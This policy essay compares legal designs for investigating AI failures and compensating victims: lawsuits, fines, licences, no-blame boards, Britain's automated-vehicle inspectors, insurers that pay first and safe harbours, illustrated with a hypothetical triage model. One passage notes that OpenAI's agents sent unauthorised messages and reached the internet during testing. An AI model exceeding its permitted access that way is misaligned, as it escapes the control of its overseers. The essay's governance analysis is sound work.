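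In the triage vendor example, when one victim in three recovers damages, testing costs the vendor $200,000 more than it saves in expected damages. Because the test cuts the chance of failure by six percentage points, the prospect of losing about $3.3 million in profit from cancelled contracts after a failure would make up the difference. A vendor with a dozen hospital customers could easily lose that much if they found out about the failure.

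People may not find out about a failure. Cursor's customers noticed at once that something was wrong and knew whom to blame, but the triage patient might not. Developers also earn their reputations through speed and impressive abilities, and a developer may lose more customers by releasing a model three months late than by releasing one with a hidden defect.

Official publicity can be effective. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers with large penalties. The economist Matthew Johnson found that nearby workplaces in the same industry then broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. One press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections would have. Most of the employers who improved had not been named themselves, so they apparently feared being next.

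### Fines, licences and recalls

A government that limits lawsuits can use other penalties to keep companies careful. Fines have an advantage over damages because a regulator can impose them for skipping a precaution before anybody is hurt. Suppose the law required the triage vendor's $400,000 test, and inspectors caught half of those who skipped it. A $900,000 fine would then cost a vendor that skipped the test $450,000 on average, which is more than the price of testing. The fine would work even on the vendor with $3 million, whose incentive to test under full liability was only $180,000.

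Inspections seem to prevent injuries. California's workplace safety agency chose some employers for inspection at random, which let David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compare them fairly with similar employers that were not chosen. The inspected firms later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs.

Fines under AI laws vary greatly. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for the largest developers. The EU's AI Act allows regulators to fine a provider of a high-risk system up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower for small companies), so a company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million. Regulators must also know which precautions to require. An inspector can check a factory for a missing guard rail, but nobody has an equally settled list of what makes a frontier model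 safe, and a plaintiff's lawyer may discover a missing test only after its absence has led to harm.

Losing a licence can cost a company more than any likely fine, as it did Cruise when California suspended its robotaxi permits. The company stands to lose future business, which may be worth much more than the money it has in the bank. Losing a licence is therefore one of the few penalties that could influence a start-up that has few assets but hopes to grow. But a regulator may hesitate to take a licence away from a company whose product hospitals rely on every day, and strict licensing can protect established developers from new competitors. American developers of general-purpose models don't currently need a licence.

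Recalls limit harm quickly but may do little to deter it when the product is software. The cost of replacing a faulty part in a million vehicles gives a carmaker good reason to find the fault earlier. But a developer can often correct its software overnight for every customer at once, as Tesla did when it added Autopilot alerts to two million cars. A recall would deter more strongly if the regulator could keep the product off the market until the developer had shown that the correction worked, because the developer would lose revenue each week.

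## Designs that combine protected investigation with liability

An accident board and a court can deal with the same failure, as they do after American air crashes. For AI, this combination would keep the threat of damages and fines and add an inquiry that could cover near misses and causes outside the developer.

Investigators and claimants need much of the same evidence. In the triage case, the engineer who knows about the skipped test has a reason to say little if the patient's lawyers can use everything the investigators learn. But if the lawyers can use none of it, the patient may be unable to prove her case even though the investigators already know what went wrong. Lawmakers therefore have to choose which evidence to protect, and how strongly.

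### What to keep out of court

The weakest protection covers only the investigators' opinions, as the American rule for the NTSB does, and leaves the engineer almost unprotected. The patient would have to pay an expert to reach the board's conclusion independently, which may cost more than a small claim is worth.

A stronger rule also protects witness statements, as British law does for rail, marine and health investigations. The patient then loses the engineer's admission. Her lawyers can question the engineer under oath, but they have to know whom to ask and which test to ask about, and by then the engineer may have forgotten the details. A detailed public report can partly make up for this loss. If the board reports that the vendor skipped a test, without naming its source, the lawyers know what to look for.

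Lawmakers could go further and protect a vendor's own root-cause analysis, in which its staff trace an incident to its contributing causes. Claimants would lose more under this design, because the vendor understands its software better than any expert they could hire. The vendor might also record unfavorable facts only in the protected document. To address this, lawmakers could protect the conclusions and recommendations but require the vendor to disclose the test results behind them, much as Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods proposed for cyberattacks.

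The strongest protection extends to derived evidence, meaning anything a claimant finds because of a protected disclosure. American criminal law applies this protection when prosecutors use immunity to compel testimony, requiring them to show later that their evidence against that witness came from an independent source. In 1990 an appeals court set aside Oliver North's convictions over the Iran-Contra affair because trial witnesses might have drawn on testimony he had given Congress under immunity. With a similar rule in civil cases, the vendor could challenge almost any document by arguing that the patient's lawyers had found it by reading the board's report, so a successful investigation could cause the patient to lose her case. The NTSB, the British transport branches and England's health investigators all work without such a rule.

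Courts can normally still obtain logs, emails, training settings and copies of the model, because these existed before the investigation began. Otherwise a company could hide a damaging email by giving it to the investigators.

With AI, it is sometimes unclear what counts as an existing record. A model's written reasoning is a log, though it may read like a witness statement, and keeping it out of court would not make any person more candid. Replays are harder to classify. If investigators run the patient's record through the old and new versions of the triage model, the results are new, and the vendor could argue that they are protected analysis. The patient would lose little if her own experts could repeat the test. A law that protects replays should therefore require the developer to keep both versions and let claimants' experts use them.

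### Britain's inspectors for automated vehicles

Britain has put such a combination into law for automated vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State for Transport to appoint inspectors, who are civil servants. The Act defines their purpose as understanding and reducing the risks of these vehicles, and expressly excludes establishing blame or liability.

Inspectors may investigate an incident on a British road if it arises from the presence of an authorised automated vehicle and causes damage or could have done so, which includes near misses. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence that the Department for Transport published in December 2025, also lists repeated near misses across a whole system among the events inspectors could examine. They could then treat a software fault shared by a thousand cars as a single case.

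The inspectors will be able to demand information, order people not to touch or alter evidence, and enter and search premises, normally with a warrant. They can operate a company's computers to access the data on them. Anyone who obstructs them, or knowingly or recklessly gives them a false statement, can go to prison for up to two years. Inspectors can also make the police share evidence and let them interview a witness first, even if the witness is a suspect. After a crash like Uber's in Tempe, an inspector could therefore speak to the safety driver before detectives did.

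It is unclear whether that driver would speak freely, because the Act does not settle how much protection the information gets. Inspectors, and anyone who gets unpublished information from them, commit an offence if they disclose it or use it for another purpose without legal authority. But ministers will decide through regulations whether courts may admit the information and the inspectors' reports. A report may not give an opinion on blame, but it may include findings from which readers could infer blame. In December 2025 the Department for Transport was still asking which purposes inspectors should be able to disclose evidence for.

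A separate regulator will be able to fine a company, order it to change its practices or compensate people, or suspend a vehicle's authorisation. The department plans a "data-sharing firewall" that will stop this regulator from obtaining the inspectors' evidence. Inspectors may still take data from the regulator, so that companies don't have to supply it twice.

The Act also gives companies a reason to be honest with the regulator. A company commits an offence if it gives false or misleading safety information or withholds information it has a duty to provide. The offence is more serious if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers who agreed to the deception can go to prison. Cruise's staff failed to tell officials aloud that its car had dragged a pedestrian,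 and penalties like these might have made them more forthcoming.

The inspectors' recommendations will not be binding, although here a regulator could act on them. The inspectors' powers may also be of little use against a foreign company that keeps its data abroad. The department asked for ideas on how inspectors could get evidence from outside the UK. Any AI board outside the United States would face the same problem with most frontier models.

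### An insurer that pays first

Compensation comes under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim without proof that anyone was careless, which is a form of no-fault compensation. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever is responsible, such as another driver or, under product liability law, the vehicle's manufacturer. The companies can still dispute fault and defects at that stage.

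This moves the technical dispute from an injured person to an insurer, which can afford experts and may handle dozens of claims involving the same software. An insurer can also charge more to cover a model that crashes often. But it will pursue the manufacturer only if it expects to recover more than the case costs, so the company that wrote the software may never face small claims. The victim can also receive less if their own conduct contributed to the accident, for example if an injured owner had not installed an update.

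The insurer has to know whether the software or a person was driving. The Department for Transport is considering requiring companies to keep the relevant data for 39 months, which covers the three years people normally have to bring an injury claim plus three months to retrieve the records. It may also require them to share data with insurers. A patient harmed by a triage model would benefit from the same rule.

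### What is in force in 2026

The insurance law applies only to vehicles on an official list, according to its first part, *Automated vehicles*. In May 2026, the government's page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* still said that the Secretary of State "will publish" that list. So the scheme had probably never paid a claim in the eight years since Parliament passed it, and nobody knows how often insurers will pursue manufacturers.

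The rules on permits for driverless passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The transport minister Simon Lightwood had called the permits a key step in implementing the 2024 Act (Lightwood (2026), *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*). But the inspectors' powers are not due until late 2027, according to the department's guidance for applicants, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026).

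Until then, companies can run pilots without a safety driver if their vehicles are on the list and insured under the 2018 Act. They must notify the authorities of collisions and other safety problems within 24 hours and report more fully within 30 days. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found in October that several companies hoped to launch passenger services in London by the end of the year, potentially the first in Europe to be fully driverless. Passengers could therefore be riding about a year before the inspectors can compel evidence, and the police would probably lead the investigation of any fatal crash.

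Many of the 80 responses to the department's consultation on safety principles favoured no-blame investigations by inspectors, according to its summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Several respondents also wanted compulsory reporting of near misses and minor incidents, because they thought the software might fail to record them or companies might choose not to report them.

The British design would be harder to copy for other kinds of AI. Drivers already have to buy insurance, and a collision usually has an obvious time and place. A hospital's insurer might agree to pay first for triage errors, but if an error delayed treatment for a heart attack, the insurer would still have to separate the harm caused by the delay from the harm caused by the heart attack. For an AI agent that works across several companies' websites, lawmakers would first have to decide who must insure it.

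### GovAI's recommendations for frontier AI

Frontier developers have neither an inspector nor an insurer of this kind. The September 2026 brief from GovAI, by Zaheed Kara, recommends seven changes to reporting rules in the EU and American states:

- make developers report near misses;
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
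- make it easier to trace an agent to those responsible for it;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- try out safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports;
- make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons with the industry.

The Hugging Face attack shows what the first three could change. OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the attack, but EU rules did not require an outside inquiry. If developers had been required to report near misses during testing, OpenAI might have had to report its agents' unauthorised messages and internet access in May or June, before the attack. Compulsory investigation would also remove the developer's power to decline an outside inquiry or limit its questions. Because OpenAI had that power, METR and Redwood could not examine its safeguards or training.

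An investigation that begins weeks after a failure depends on what the developer has kept. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving records of the organisation as well as the software, including later design changes, documented safeguards, and who approved or escalated decisions. These records would help explain why OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue on 27 June. But keeping more user data reduces privacy, so the rule should treat conversations, which may be intimate, separately from records of a company's own decisions.

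GovAI is right to recommend a trial of safe harbours before anyone adopts them widely, since the evidence that legal protection makes companies more candid is mixed. Near misses would be a sensible place to start, because nobody has been hurt and the protection takes no compensation away from a victim. Officials could see whether reports become more frequent and more detailed.

### Safe harbours in American bills

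A safe harbour limits penalties or liability for those who meet stated conditions, such as prompt reporting. It can leave a victim worse off than evidence protection does, because a victim who proves every fact may still recover nothing.

The proposals differ in what a company must do to get this protection. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from an AI policy think tank, would shield developers from liability arising from their participation in a scheme for reporting problems to the government. It would also penalize negligent or deliberate misreporting.

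The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead reward developers for publishing information about their products. It would protect them from civil suits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their AI to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model and its design, warn professionals about known weaknesses, and update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a serious new fault. The protection would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

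If the triage vendor met those conditions, the patient might have to sue the hospital or its staff instead, even if the software was mainly at fault. The bill would encourage better documentation, which could help a hospital decide whether to buy the software, but it would limit the vendor's liability without requiring the vendor to explain a failure to an investigator.

The main federal draft of 2026 is the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June. It has sections on outside audits by licensed organisations and on protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. None of its section headings refers to an accident board or a safe harbour for developers that report incidents, but it would renew the existing cybersecurity law, which protects companies that share signs of an attack. Its definition of a "critical safety incident"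 includes loss of control of a model and the failure of measures meant to reduce risk. Unlike most of California's definition, it does not require anyone to be hurt.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the draft's core provisions on frontier AI as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The draft would override some state laws on developing AI models, so the details of any federal reporting duty could matter more than those of California's.

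### Keeping the reckless out

A safe harbour might protect a developer that releases a dangerous model, waits for an incident and then reports it on time. The usual remedy is to deny protection for deliberate harm, concealment and late reports. The Danish and American aviation schemes already exclude late reports and deliberate acts.

The size of the discount for confessing also matters. Suppose the law fines a vendor $900,000 for skipping the $400,000 test of the triage update, but the authorities catch only one in five vendors that stay silent. A vendor that skips the test and hides it expects to pay $180,000 in fines, which is less than the test costs, so a vendor that cares only about money will skip the test and stay silent. If the law waives the whole fine for vendors that confess, the vendor will confess but still skip the test, because skipping it now carries no fine.

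A partial discount can work better if the law also punishes concealment more heavily. Suppose a vendor pays half the fine if it confesses to a breach, and triple if it hides the breach and the authorities find out. Confessing then costs $450,000 and hiding costs $540,000 on average, so the vendor would rather confess, but the test costs less than either.

These figures leave out damages. A vendor that confesses may alert patients who would otherwise never have known to sue, so it will also want protection from their claims. Lawmakers should be much more reluctant to grant that, because reducing a fine costs the public a little money, while barring a claim can leave an injured person without compensation. They could instead give the engineer strong protection, including a ban on retaliation, and leave the company liable.

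Deadlines should run from the day a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident, because poor monitoring delays discovery.

Recklessness is the hardest exclusion to apply. A no-fault board cannot decide whether a vendor was reckless, so a court or regulator would have to decide from logs, emails and its own interviews. If the only proof that managers knew of the danger is in a protected statement, the exclusion may never take effect. In England, the High Court can order disclosure despite this protection, which makes serious wrongdoing easier to punish but prevents investigators from promising witnesses complete secrecy.

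### The triage failure under four designs

Suppose the vendor skipped the test, the hospital had dropped the nurse's second check, and 40 other hospitals installed the same update. The patient's prospects and what those hospitals learn would depend heavily on which design was in place.

If lawsuits are the only recourse, nothing happens unless she learns that a model ranked her and finds a lawyer. Her experts eventually study the logs and both versions of the model under a protective order. The vendor's lawyers commission their own review and keep it privileged. If she settles, the public may see only her complaint, and the other hospitals may never learn why the vendor replaced the update. An insurer pays her, perhaps five years after the injury, and her lawyer takes about a third. The vendor has a reason to test its next update, but only in proportion to how many patients it expects will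 sue.

An investigator invited by the vendor could start within weeks and publish within months. The vendor would choose which logs to share and might insist on editing the report, as OpenAI did. Engineers might speak openly because their employer had asked them to. But the investigator would have no right to the hospital's records and could miss the decision about the nurse. A pledge to publish the findings, which Sipics proposed for Utah (StateScoop), would reduce the vendor's control. The patient would still have to sue for compensation, although the report could help her lawyers. Liability would give the vendor the same incentive to test as before, but the vendor could choose not to invite an investigator if it expected bad findings.

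If the law required the vendor or hospital to report the injury, a statutory board working alongside the courts could investigate without waiting for an invitation or a lawsuit. On the first day it could order the vendor and hospital to preserve their records, and it could then copy the logs and both versions of the model. It could warn the other 40 hospitals within weeks and publish a full report in a year or two. Her lawyers could not use what the engineer and the nurse told the board, but they could obtain the original logs through discovery and question both witnesses themselves.

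The vendor or the hospital would still pay her through a settlement or judgment, possibly years later. If the law copied Britain's insurance rule, an insurer could pay her first, perhaps within months, and then seek repayment from the vendor. The vendor's expected damages might rise, because the board's report would alert other injured patients. Higher expected damages would give the vendor more reason to test, but they would also give its lawyers more reason to prepare every engineer before an interview.

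If a fund replaced lawsuits, the patient would apply without a lawyer and show how much damage the delay had added. The board and the fund would see the logs, though she might not. The board would publish the same kind of report. The fund could pay her within months, though probably less than a court would award. The engineer and the vendor would no longer face a damages suit, but the vendor's reason to test would depend on fines and the levy it paid.

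The levy could discourage candour again, because every admission would cost the vendor money if the fund used the board's interviews to decide how much the vendor owed. The fund would therefore have to set the levy from logs and its own findings. No claimant would have a personal stake in challenging a vendor that denied having a record, the way the Key Largo plaintiffs challenged Tesla, so a board would need the staff and persistence to do it.

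No country has tried all four designs on the same kind of software, so the ratings below are judgements about their likely effects.

| Design | Candour | Deterrence | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits only | Low: lawyers control what staff write and say, though discovery can force out records | Moderate where victims can sue; weak for small or hidden harms | Potentially full, but slow, and many victims get nothing |
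| Investigator invited by the company | High when the company wants an inquiry; none when it refuses | Same liability as with lawsuits only, plus some pressure from publicity | Still through lawsuits, with some help from a public report |
| Statutory board beside lawsuits | Moderate to high if the law protects statements and bars retaliation; companies remain guarded | Probably the strongest, because damages remain and more failures come to light | Still slow, unless an insurer has to pay first |
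| Statutory board with a fund replacing lawsuits | Potentially the highest, if the fund cannot use protected statements to set levies | Weak with a flat levy; potentially strong with experience rating and fines | Fastest and widest, but often smaller, and victims lose the right to sue |
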